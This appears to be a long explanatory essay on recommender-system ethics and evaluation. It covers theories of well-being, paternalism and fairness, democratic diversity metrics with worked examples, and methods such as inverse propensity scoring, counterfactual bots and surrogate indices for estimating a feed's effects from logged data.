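A platform guided by actual desires would first have to decide which ones to count. A user may want to watch the next video, lose weight and spend her evenings differently. Kleinberg's model resolves this by giving priority to what she wants on reflection. In practice, a platform could ask her what she wants in the morning as well as during a session, and ask about her broader aims as well as single videos.

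Nobody can observe informed desires directly, but an experiment could approximate them. The platform could tell a random group of viewers how much of their feed concerns dieting and what doctors think of the methods shown, wait a day, and then ask what they want to see. If they wanted less dieting content than a group that wasn't told, missing facts would explain part of the original wish. This would help in the false-belief story but wouldn't change the verdict on the eating disorder, where the woman already knows the facts. A desire theorist could add that her wishes count only if she would have them when well, but that relies on a judgement about health, which an objective list supplies.

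An objective list requires data on the goods themselves, in this case mostly health data that platforms don't have. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* lists 32 values that could serve as a starting point, though it doesn't present them as a theory of well-being. The list includes both health and privacy, which conflict here because the platform can't find out whether dieting videos are harming a particular viewer without prying. The platform could reduce this conflict by studying groups. It could show fewer dieting videos to a random half of frequent viewers, while outside researchers gave both halves a confidential screening questionnaire for eating disorders. The platform would then learn the average effect without diagnosing anyone.

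Some evidence of this danger comes from a 2023 Amnesty International study of TikTok, cited in *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025). Users who showed an interest in mental health quickly received videos that romanticised self-harm and eating disorders. This finding concerns what the feed showed and doesn't establish effects on users' health. Theories of well-being also differ on how to judge effects that researchers have measured. People who left Facebook before the 2018 American elections reported higher well-being but knew less about the news. A hedonist would count the rise in well-being as a gain and the lost knowledge as neutral in itself, but someone who considers knowledge part of well-being would have to weigh the gain against the loss.

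### Are preferences too thin a guide?

The problem with informed desires is part of a wider problem with preferences. A preference ranks options, such as dieting videos above travel videos, without showing why a person ranks them that way. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships. The ranking is the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to repair preferences by leaving out choices made under addiction, or by correcting for ignorance and bias. Edelman and colleagues reply that a preference ranking doesn't show which conditions to exclude or how much information is enough. Whoever decides relies on outside judgements about what a good life involves.

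They add that surveys have the same problem, because nobody can ask about every possible comparison. To learn whether a person values integrity, for example, an interviewer must already know to ask about choices between honesty and kindness. Preferences also leave out the reasons people give each other. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, a system that stores only the rankings will treat a disagreement about principle like a difference in taste.

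*Full-Stack Alignment* recommends "thick models of value", which represent reasons, social context and relationships between values as well as rankings. In one example, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what people would pay attention to when deciding, for instance whether the answer is supportive, rather than recording a slogan such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice". A criterion counts as a value only if it isn't merely a means to something else. In a similar interview about dieting, the woman with diabetes might say she wants to lose weight so that she has the energy to play with her grandchildren. A feed built on that answer could include walking routes and cooking with friends, which she would never have been shown based on her viewing record. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge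 that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

One objection to replacing preferences is that it invites paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. If designers may dismiss some wishes as addictions or fads rather than values, they can overrule almost anyone. Edelman and colleagues try to avoid this by restricting the form of values but leaving their content open, much as grammar restricts how people form sentences but not what they say. The comparison works for the woman with diabetes, because the interview only helps her explain what she wants. It is less convincing for the woman with an eating disorder, who may sincerely describe thinness as part of living well. A system that accepts her answer protects her no better than one based on preferences. Rejecting her answer because illness has distorted her thinking would mean judging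 the content of her values, which the approach is supposed to leave open.

Liberals have a principled reason to leave users' choices alone. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, explains that on a liberal view people may fill their time with cat videos and celebrity news if they like, as long as the choice really is theirs. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, also objects to a private company deciding what deserves people's attention. But he thinks deferring to users' preferences has failed too, because in practice it has meant optimising for engagement. Platforms also influence the preferences they would defer to.

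A platform has to show the videos in some order, so it can't avoid the problem by declining to judge. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) write in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* that "any nudging embeds values". Lazar grants that a chronological feed has one real advantage, since nobody at the company ranks posts by merit and so nobody claims to know better than the users. But users then have to do the filtering themselves, and the platform gives up one way to limit harmful material.

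So we can't object to a ranking just because it influences choices. The charge of paternalism is strongest when a platform acts against what a person would want on reflection. John Stuart Mill thought it acceptable to stop someone from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. Correcting a false belief about fasting is similar. The eating-disorder story is the only one in which the platform has to override a wish the person would still have after getting correct information. Many people would accept that from a doctor, but a doctor can examine the patient, while the platform has to guess from a viewing record.

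Suppose 50 of every 1,000 frequent viewers of dieting videos have an eating disorder, and a model correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 45 people who have an eating disorder and 95 who don't. If the platform changed the feeds of everyone flagged, roughly two-thirds of the people affected would have no eating disorder, and some of them might be following medical advice. A modest change, such as mixing in other subjects, is easier to justify at that error rate than removing the videos.

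### Harms, rights and risks

Well-being is only one part of what a platform owes people. Milano and colleagues reviewed the literature on the ethics of recommender systems and sorted the problems along two dimensions. A recommender can reduce somebody's utility (roughly, how well things go for them) or violate their rights. It can do so immediately or expose them to a risk. Their examples are:

| | Immediate harm | Exposure to risk |
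|---|---|---|
| Utility | Inaccurate recommendations | A/B testing |
| Rights | Unfair treatment | Leaks of sensitive information |

Rights differ from utility because they limit what a platform may do even when violating them would benefit people overall. Risk also matters separately from harm, because exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if no harm results, just as a negligent doctor wrongs a patient who happens to recover. A platform that records that a viewer probably has an eating disorder is therefore accountable for that risk as soon as it stores the record, even if the record never leaks.

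Giving users more control is an attractive response to concerns about paternalism and privacy, but Milano and colleagues point out some drawbacks. A user who filters out dieting videos reveals to the platform that she finds them distressing or unwelcome. Filters also shift responsibility onto users, who differ in how well they understand the technology, and the people who most need protection may be the least able to set it up. Milano and colleagues are equally doubtful about a 2009 proposal for a "eudaimonic" recommender, which would help people find satisfaction through deep engagement with the world. Such a system would need an account of the good human life, and philosophers haven't agreed on one after thousands of years.

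The review "Recommender Systems and Their Ethical Challenges" identifies six areas of concern: inappropriate content, privacy, autonomy and personal identity, opacity, fairness, and social effects. Researchers had studied most of these from the point of view of the person receiving the recommendations, and had paid much less attention to creators and the wider public.

### Who gets the attention?

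The computer scientist Robin Burke distinguishes between recommender systems that aim at fairness to users, to providers (such as musicians, sellers or video creators), or to both. Users have an interest in relevant recommendations, and providers have an interest in reaching people who might like their work.

A recommender can treat users unfairly without anybody intending it. Suppose a job site rarely shows engineering posts to women. Few women click on them, and the system predicts that women aren't interested. Milano and colleagues describe this kind of feedback loop as one of two main sources of bias in the data, the other being existing social patterns that put some groups at a disadvantage. A platform could look for unfairness by comparing the recommendations that different groups receive, but it would also need evidence of what people want that doesn't come from their reactions to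 earlier recommendations.

Fairness to creators can conflict with users' interests. Suppose 1,000 viewers each see one video, and each has a 50% chance of liking creator A's video and a 49% chance of liking creator B's. A platform that always shows the video with the higher chance can expect 500 likes, but B has no audience. If it splits the views equally, it can expect 495 likes and B reaches 500 people. Giving up five likes to support B's career seems reasonable, but a platform makes such choices for millions of creators, and the gaps are often larger. In *Evaluating recommender systems*, Milano calls this the aggregation problem. It may be hard to compare the interests of different groups, such as viewers' enjoyment and creators' income, from a neutral standpoint.

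Lazar treats the question as one of justice, because attention is scarce and platforms decide who gets it. He argues that theories of free expression can't settle it, since they mainly concern when to leave speakers alone, and platforms can't avoid deciding who reaches whom. He borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people with the same talent and motivation should have the same chance of getting a desirable job. For speakers, this means audiences may differ with talent and effort but not with morally irrelevant traits such as race. Lazar goes further than the political theorists Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung, who defend a fair opportunity to speak but deny that anybody has a right to listeners. He thinks treating people as equals gives each of them some claim to an appropriate audience, though they can forfeit it by what they say.

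Lazar wants platforms to serve audiences' interests, such as knowledge, cooperation and entertainment, as well as possible. He adds that members of marginalised groups shouldn't have worse prospects because of their social position. Neither speakers nor audiences automatically take priority, so a large benefit to audiences could justify less equal opportunities for speakers.

A platform could apply the principle for speakers by asking a random sample of viewers to rate posts without seeing who wrote them, then checking whether equally rated posts by different groups reach audiences of similar size. Viewers' tastes may reflect prejudice, which would make the check less reliable. But the ratings would still be a better measure of talent than predicted engagement, which partly depends on how much exposure each creator had before.

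Lazar also explains how a feed can cause harm when no single creator has done anything seriously wrong. He imagines a man trapped in a tank and a thousand people who can each add one litre of water. No one person's litre would drown him, but 700 litres will. A hundred mild dieting videos could harm a vulnerable viewer in the same way. Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 1,000 independent showings had a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a relapse, the chance of at least one relapse would be about 63%. Banning the creators would be out of proportion to what each did. Lazar holds the platform responsible because it brings the separate posts together, and he thinks it should limit how far they spread. For dieting videos, that could mean capping how many one person sees in a session, which would affect each creator only slightly.

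### What does democracy need from a feed?

Some of the goods a recommender could promote belong to the public as a whole. Lazar's main example is civic robustness, meaning that people affected by power can find one another, learn what the powerful are doing and hold them to account. This requires reliable information and enough trust between citizens for them to act together. Research on news recommenders has gone further in turning such goals into measurements.

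Computer scientists have usually measured diversity by how different the items in a list are. For example, a search for "orange" should return results about the fruit, the colour and the telecom company. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls this descriptive diversity and contrasts it with normative diversity, which serves social goals such as including different voices. A list of stories about football, baking and the weather is descriptively diverse, but it wouldn't help readers decide how to vote.

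Helberger argues that what counts as good diversity depends on what one expects of citizens. Liberal theories expect them mainly to vote, so a recommender may follow their interests for most of the year and make sure they hear about elections and crises. Following their interests can even benefit democracy by helping experts become more expert. Participatory theorists expect citizens to take an active part in public life, so a recommender might suggest political news to someone who reads only about celebrities. Deliberative theorists want people to test their opinions against opposing ones. For them, personalisation is useful because it can find arguments a particular reader hasn't met, though steering readers this way can become manipulation.

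Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, added critical theories, which emphasise voices that powerful groups ignore, and proposed five metrics:

- *Calibration* measures how closely recommendations match a reader's past choices, in topic or style.
- *Fragmentation* measures how far different readers see different news stories.
- *Activation* measures how emotional the articles are.
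- *Representation* measures the balance of opinions.
- *Alternative voices* measures how often people from minority groups appear, relative to their presence in the available articles.

Each theory sets different targets:

| Theory | Stories readers share | Balance of opinions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Few | No target | No target |
| Participatory | Many | In proportion to their prevalence | Moderately emotional |
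| Deliberative | Many | Equal | Calm |
| Critical | No target | Rare opinions most prominent | Highly emotional |

These targets can lead to conflicting judgements of the same empirical result. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on Twitter users' stated preferences. It was calmer than the platform's own feed, mostly because it left out posts by users' political opponents. A liberal could accept this omission as the users' choice, while a deliberative theorist would welcome the calmer tone but object that users had lost the arguments they most needed to hear.

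The representation metric compares the mix of opinions in the recommendations with a target mix:

representation = Σ *p*(*o*) × log[*p*(*o*) / *q*(*o*)]

Here *p*(*o*) is the share of opinion *o* in the target mix, *q*(*o*) is its share in the recommendations, and the sum covers all the opinions. The result is 0 if the two mixes match, and it rises as they differ more. The target depends on the theory. Participatory theorists use the mix in the available articles, deliberative theorists use equal shares, and critical theorists use the available mix inverted, so that rarer opinions get larger shares.

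Suppose a town is arguing about a new road, and 80% of the opinions in the available articles are in favour. For a feed that is split equally, the score against the participatory target is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), which comes to 0.19 with natural logarithms. Three possible feeds get these scores, where lower is better:

| Opinions in the feed (for/against) | Participatory target (80/20) | Deliberative target (50/50) | Critical target (20/80) |
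|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 50/50 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 20/80 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0 |

Each feed is perfect according to one theory and flawed according to the others. Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't rank the theories and think each media company should choose one that fits its mission. That is reasonable for a newspaper, whose readers can switch to another paper, but harder to defend for a platform that carries much of a country's political debate, because people disagree about who should make that choice.

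The original metric ignores order, so it gives the same score whether the opposing article comes first or last. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues later developed RADio, a framework that gives more weight to items near the top and uses a different formula, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which uses RADio, notes that the scores run from 0 to 1 but have no built-in "good" or "bad" value.

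Recommendations can diverge strongly from the available articles without being balanced. *D-RDW* (2025) compares several news recommenders and aims for strong divergence because its dataset mentions political parties unequally. In the road example, however, an equally split feed has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.07 from the available articles, without weighting for order, while a feed with only the majority opinion scores higher, at about 0.11. The divergence score alone would therefore favour the one-sided feed, although the conventional diversity measures that *D-RDW* also reports would expose it.

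The metrics also depend on which theories their designers considered. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) criticises the field for relying mostly on liberal and deliberative theories and ignoring agonism, a democratic theory that treats lasting conflict as a normal part of politics. An agonist might want the road's supporters and opponents to meet in the feed without expecting them to agree.

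### What a better formula can't settle

Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn that their metrics simplify ideas that social scientists have disputed for decades. They cite the "formalism trap", the mistake of thinking that mathematics can capture the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness. Their alternative-voices metric, for example, counts mentions of people from minority groups, so a feed could improve its score with hostile articles about them. Someone also has to decide who belongs to a minority, and software that guesses gender or ethnicity from names will misclassify people. The activation metric uses emotional language as a stand-in for whether an article moves readers to act, though anger can also make people turn away. All five metrics describe what a feed contains. They don't measure whether it makes anyone a better-informed or more tolerant citizen, which is a separate, causal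 question.

Machidon argues more broadly that technical solutions need to be combined with law and education. "Algorethics", a term associated with Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the Vatican on AI, means building ethical principles into algorithms. Machidon considers this necessary but inadequate, because recommender systems reduce people to measurable traits and operate within businesses that put engagement first.

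The complaint about measurable traits is weaker than it may seem. Hospitals also reduce patients to numbers for some purposes, and a platform that abandoned measurement would still have to put one post above another. The point about business is stronger, since a company can calculate a diversity score perfectly and give it a weight of zero. A metric can also help with ethical disagreement, though it can't end it. For example, the three scores for the road debate show editors which theory of democracy their feed currently serves.

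Machidon also draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of moral deskilling. Just as automation led to a decline in manual craft, recommendations may weaken people's ability to look for other views and judge them. Machidon does not measure whether this happens. But if the ability to choose well is part of a good life, then some of the value comes from making the choice oneself, and a more accurate ranking can't replace that. A feed that stopped after twenty posts, or asked people what they came for, might leave more choices to them.

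## What can logged data show about a recommender's effects?

An A/B test is the most direct way for a platform to find out which ranking best achieves its goals for users, but each test takes weeks, and the users in it may get a worse feed than before. Platforms already have logs of what they showed each person and how that person responded. If engineers could use these logs to calculate how people would have responded to a different ranking, they could compare many rankings without trying any of them on users.

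### Why logs mislead

A log contains responses only to items that the old system showed. Suppose people who got recommendations for cookery videos watched four times as many as everyone else. The system recommended the videos to those people because they already seemed to like cooking. Their taste led to both the recommendations and the viewing, so it confounds the comparison. Some of them would have searched for the videos anyway.

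Tests on logged data also favour new systems that resemble the old one, as Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) point out in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. If a new system recommends a documentary that the old one never showed, the log contains no view of it. A test that scores recommendations by how well they match past behaviour will count the documentary as a mistake, even if the user would have loved it. Academic research has the same problem, because many researchers test their methods on public data from MovieLens. This film website uses collaborative filtering, so other collaborative filtering systems will probably do well on its data.

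The problem can grow when a platform retrains its system on behaviour that the system influenced. Chaney and colleagues simulated this feedback loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. They compared several common kinds of recommender with an ideal one given everyone's true tastes. When they trained each recommender only once, similar users' choices briefly became more alike and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step, similar users' choices overlapped more than under the ideal recommender, and the overlap kept growing without making the recommendations more useful. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had converged most with those of similar users.

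Because tastes were fixed, the recommendations alone must have caused the convergence. But the simulated users already knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it, so the recommendations could add little information. Real viewers know much less about a film they haven't seen. The simulation is therefore good evidence that retraining can narrow what people choose, but weak evidence of how much it does so on a real platform.

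### Reweighting the log

In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that giving different weights to different parts of the data could reduce the convergence and make recommendations more useful. The standard version of this idea is inverse propensity scoring. A propensity is the probability that the old system would show a particular item to a particular person. The method multiplies each logged outcome by a weight:

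weight = new system's probability of showing the item ÷ old system's probability of showing it

The average of the weighted outcomes, over all the impressions in the log, estimates how well the new system would do. (An impression is one showing of one item to one person.)

Suppose a log has 1,000 impressions. The old system showed item A 900 times, and 90 users were satisfied. It showed item B to 100 users chosen at random, and 20 were satisfied. Overall, 11% of users were satisfied. The method gives these estimates for three other systems:

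| New system | Weight for A | Weight for B | Estimated share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows A | 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 | 0 | 90 × 1.11 ÷ 1,000 = 0.10 |
| Shows each half the time | 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 | (90 × 0.56 + 20 × 5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.15 |
| Always shows B | 0 | 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 | 20 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.20 |

Each user who saw B stands in for ten users, because the old system showed B to only one in ten.

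The reason this works in general is that the old system's probabilities cancel out. For a given user, let *p*(*a*) be the old system's probability of showing item *a*, *n*(*a*) the new system's, and *r*(*a*) the chance that the item satisfies the user. The expected weighted outcome is:

Σ *p*(*a*) × [*n*(*a*) ÷ *p*(*a*)] × *r*(*a*) = Σ *n*(*a*) × *r*(*a*)

The right-hand side is the satisfaction the new system would produce. We don't need to know *r*(*a*) or model the user's taste, as long as the log includes the correct probabilities. Engineers have used this kind of reasoning for more than a decade. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) used causal inference to predict the effects of changing how Microsoft's search engine Bing placed ads.

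### When the old system showed B to its fans

The estimate of 0.20 depends on the old system having chosen B's viewers at random. Suppose instead that 200 of the 1,000 users are fans of B's creator, and that the old system showed B to 30% of fans but only 5% of other users:

| | Fans | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who saw B | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Satisfied by B | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Users who saw A | 140 | 760 | 900 |
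| Satisfied by A | 14 | 76 | 90 |

The totals are the same as before, so an analyst who used a propensity of 10% for everyone would again get 0.20. With the correct propensities, the estimate for always showing B is (18 ÷ 0.3 + 2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 1,000, or 0.10. Switching everyone to B would therefore lower satisfaction slightly, from 11% to 10%, although the analyst expected it to almost double. Based on the same log, showing B to fans and A to everyone else would do better, satisfying an estimated 14%.

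Reweighting can't help if the old system showed B only to fans. Suppose it showed B to half of them, and 20 of those 100 were satisfied. The correct weights give 20 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.04, which counts the other 800 users as unsatisfied. Nobody knows how they would respond to B, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.84. Reweighting requires what statisticians call overlap, which means the old system must have had some chance of showing each user everything the new one might show them.

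Feeds often violate this condition. A system that always sorts posts by score shows a given user the same order every time, so every other order has zero probability. If engineers then raise the reply weight from 1 to 10, the new ranking will show that user top posts that the old one never placed there. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that methods relying on randomness in the old ranking are severely biased in this situation. Some randomness may still not be enough, because ten posts can appear in more than 3.6 million orders and a log will contain few of them.

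### Rarely shown items

Small propensities also make estimates noisy. If B satisfies 20% of users and the log contains 1,000 impressions, a 10% chance of showing B on each impression gives an estimate that is typically off by about 0.04. With a 1% chance, the typical error rises to about 0.14. With a 0.1% chance, the old system might show B only once, and the estimate would be 1 if that user was satisfied and 0 if not.

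One remedy is to cap the weights, which reduces the noise but introduces bias, as *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) explains. In the original example, a cap of 5 would halve B's estimate, from 0.20 to 0.10. Another remedy, doubly robust estimation, starts with a model's prediction and uses the weighted log only to correct the model's errors. If a model predicted that B would satisfy 15% of users, the 100 impressions of B would contain 5 more satisfied users than predicted. Weighting those 5 by 10 and dividing by 1,000 adds 0.05 to the predicted 0.15, so the estimate is again 0.20. If the predictions are good, the large weights apply only to small errors, so the result is less noisy.

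A platform can also plan which items to show so that its log is more useful for evaluation. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a service with 10,000 items and a new system that would choose among the ten best for each user. When the service concentrated on the ten items with the highest predicted appeal, 1,000 logged impressions gave as accurate an estimate of the new system's performance as 100,000 impressions spread evenly across all 10,000 items. Users would also see fewer items they disliked. But the platform could not use the concentrated log to evaluate a system that recommended anything else.

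Douglas and colleagues assume that each user sees one recommendation and that users don't affect each other. They note that these assumptions may fail in feeds that show several items at once and on social networks. If giving replies more weight in the ranking leads people to write angrier posts, the old log won't contain those posts, and reweighting the logged data can't add them.

### Does it work in practice?

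Netflix uses inverse propensity scoring to choose the image or preview clip it shows members for each title. For a small share of its traffic, it picks images at random and records the exact probability of each choice. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates from this data with A/B test results.

For preview clips, the gains predicted from the log were 0.33% and 0.38% for two new models. In the A/B test, the same models increased viewing by 0.187% and 0.193%, respectively. The models ranked in the same order both times, but the test results are so close that the match could be luck.

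The findings for artwork were less straightforward. One model learned from data on all five of Netflix's image formats together. Estimates from the log suggested it would improve results by 2.2% for one format and 1.7% for another, with little change for the other three, but it had no significant effect on the main measure in the A/B test. Only a version that also analysed the content of the images had a significant effect, raising that measure by 0.127%. One possible reason for the mismatch is that a better image for one title can draw viewers away from others, which offsets part of the gain. Netflix uses such estimates to decide what to test, and they seem useful for that, but they can't replace the A/B test.

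### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Outside researchers rarely get a platform's propensities, but they can sometimes find a natural experiment, an event that changed what people saw for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, used sudden jumps in visits to Amazon's product pages to estimate how many clicks its recommendations caused.

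About 30% of the page views in their data came from clicks on recommendations. But someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway. If so, the researchers call it a convenience click. They call a click causal if the person wouldn't have viewed the page without the recommendation.

They looked for days when visits to one product rose at least fivefold while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed roughly constant. The second condition matters because many events raise interest in both the product and those recommended beside it. When George Saunders went on television to promote a new book, some viewers probably became curious about his older books too. If direct visits to a recommended product hardly change, interest in it probably hasn't changed either, so any extra clicks on the recommendation come from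 people who found the product that way.

Suppose a product page normally gets 100 visits a day, which lead to 12 clicks on its recommendations. One day it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The 1,000 extra visits produce 30 extra clicks, a causal rate of 3%. At that rate, only 3 of the usual 12 clicks would be causal, and the other 9 would be convenience clicks.

The real data covered 2.1 million people who had agreed to share their browsing history through a Microsoft toolbar, and contained more than 4,000 suitable jumps. The causal rate was about 3%, and at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway. If that held for all of Amazon's recommendations, they would account for about 8% of page views rather than 30%. In a 2012 randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, recommendations raised page views by a similar amount, 5% to 9%.

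The estimate applies to people who arrive during a sudden jump, and they may differ from ordinary visitors. E-books were also over-represented among the products. Every visitor saw the same "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations, so personalised ones might cause a larger share of their clicks. Convenience clicks also have value, since they save people a search. But the study is strong evidence against the common practice of crediting a recommender with every click it receives.

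### Replaying a viewer's history with bots

Researchers can also approximate a counterfactual by giving several automated accounts the same viewing history and then having them behave differently. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) did this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* to test whether YouTube leads people toward more partisan videos.

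The experiment used the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four bots logged in to YouTube and played the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then played the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed simple rules: one always played the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

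The bots that followed recommendations played less-partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist channels and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right ones. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to playing the videos in a centrist viewer's history. After about 30 videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

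Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewers' own preferences explain most of what they watch. This is persuasive evidence against the claim that YouTube pulls people toward extremes whenever they let it choose. It is weaker evidence about what those people would have watched without a recommender, because the recommender had already influenced their real histories. A person who watched far-right videos in 2022 may have found some of them through recommendations, but in the comparison they all count as the person's own preference. Bots also have no tastes that a recommendation could change.

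The results also have practical limits. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, the histories left out viewing on phones, and the results apply only to the system YouTube has used since it changed its recommendations in 2019.

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* found that YouTube mainly recommended videos that matched users' politics, and that recommendations became slightly more extreme as a viewing session went on. Videos from channels that promote conspiracy theories, white identity politics and similar material never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations, but more than 32% of users encountered them.

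The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. The audit compares recommendations early in a session with those later on, while the bot study compares recommendations with what a particular person watched. A feed can lean toward a viewer's side and still be more moderate than the viewer's own choices.

### What Netflix's recommendations add

A company can combine a log with its own experiments, which outsiders can't do. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a study first posted in November 2025, estimated how much viewing Netflix's recommendations cause. They used 35 days of data on about two million American members and 7,000 titles. In their model, a member chooses one title a day or none, and the appeal of each title is a sum:

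appeal = match with the member's taste + bonus if recommended + chance

The model infers taste from what the member has watched. Netflix recommends titles that suit people's tastes, so the match and the bonus usually occur together. But Netflix also varies its recommendations somewhat at random to learn, so two members with similar histories can see different titles. The researchers used these differences to estimate the bonus. This works only if the model accounts for everything about a member that affects the recommendations. Otherwise, the estimated bonus could include some of the effect of taste.

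They therefore checked the model against a randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million members each. For five weeks, each group saw more of some kinds of title, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer of others. The researchers measured what members watched instead of the titles that lost prominence. For example, if those titles lost 100 plays and 30 of them went to a certain comedy, the diversion to that comedy was 30%. The model's predicted diversions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones and explained 73% of their variation. Estimating the bonus directly from part of the experiment gave similar results.

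The researchers then simulated other recommenders, with these results relative to Netflix's current system:

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, a standard method of a decade earlier | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a member watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, which rises as fewer titles account for more of the viewing. By this measure, Netflix's current system spreads viewing almost as widely as random recommendations would. Chaney's simulation suggested that recommenders make people's choices more alike, and the older methods in this table do concentrate viewing. The Netflix result suggests that a newer design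 can avoid much of this concentration, though similar people could still be watching the same things even when viewing is spread evenly across titles.

The study also shows that simply comparing viewing rates in the logs would overstate the effect of recommendations by about a factor of two. Viewers who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than an average member who isn't. On average, 51% of this difference exists because the system picks people who were already more likely to watch. Another 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and 42% comes from picking people who respond to it more strongly than average.

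These figures depend on the model more than the randomised check might suggest. The experiment changed recommendations about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, but replacing them all with random titles would be a far bigger change. Members might then stop trusting the recommendations, so the real loss could exceed 16%. The model also gives a title the same bonus for every member, so the 42% figure relies on the model's formula for turning appeal into probability. Five of the six authors worked at Netflix and have a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. The experiment reduces the concern about bias, but outsiders can't repeat it.

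### Predicting the long run from the first two weeks

The studies described so far measure immediate responses, but a company may care more about whether people still subscribe a year later. Waiting a year for each test is impractical, so companies use surrogates, short-term measures that predict the long-term outcome. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a method for combining several surrogates into a surrogate index.

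An analyst uses past data to build an index that predicts the long-term outcome from short-term behaviour. Suppose each extra day of use in the first two weeks is associated with a 2-percentage-point higher chance of still subscribing a year later. The analyst then runs a short experiment and applies the index to both groups. If a new ranking adds half a day of use on average, the index predicts a 1-percentage-point increase in the share of users still subscribing after a year.

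*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. First, the short experiment must be properly randomised, possibly after accounting for known differences between users. Second, the relationship in the past data must still hold in the new experiment (comparability), which it might not if a strong competitor has appeared since. Third, the ranking a person got must not help predict their long-term outcome once we know their short-term behaviour and background (surrogacy).

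Surrogacy is the hardest of these to defend. It fails if a ranking affects people in ways that the short-term measures miss. In Facebook's two-year test of removing quality signals, for example, an index based on the first month's activity would probably have predicted a gain instead of the eventual loss. Surrogacy can also fail because of a hidden common cause. People with more free time may use a service more and keep it longer, in which case getting busy people to use it more won't keep them subscribed. A change can even raise short-term engagement while lowering retention, which is known as the surrogate paradox (*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, 2024).

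*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is the best test of the method on a recommender platform. It compared predictions from 14 days of data with the effects measured on day 63 for 1,098 experimental groups at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if only 5% of changes had a detectable effect, a method that always predicted "no effect" would also be right 95% of the time. The share of clearly beneficial changes that the index would have detected is more informative, and it was 65% to 79%. The study also doesn't show whether a 14-day index would catch a reversal that takes two years.

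Companies can reduce the problem of hidden common causes by studying how changes in past experiments affected both the short-term measure and the long-term one, instead of relying on differences between users. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix used 123 past A/B tests to build and check a new short-term measure this way, and had since calculated it for 257 tests. This method still assumes the next change will work like the earlier ones. A measure that did well when engineers were improving recommendations might fail for a change meant to make people use the service less but enjoy it more.

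### Whose outcome is in the log?

All of these methods estimate an effect on the recorded outcome. A platform could therefore favour one ranking after reweighting a log of completed views and another after reweighting survey answers, even if both estimates were correct.

A platform could get more from these methods by recording better measures of outcomes. For example, Netflix could ask some of the members who see randomly chosen images whether they were glad they watched, and reweight their answers instead of their plays. It would have to adjust for people who didn't reply, but the log would already contain the probability of showing each image. To measure outcomes such as sleep, knowledge of the news or trust in political opponents, researchers would have to follow people outside the app.

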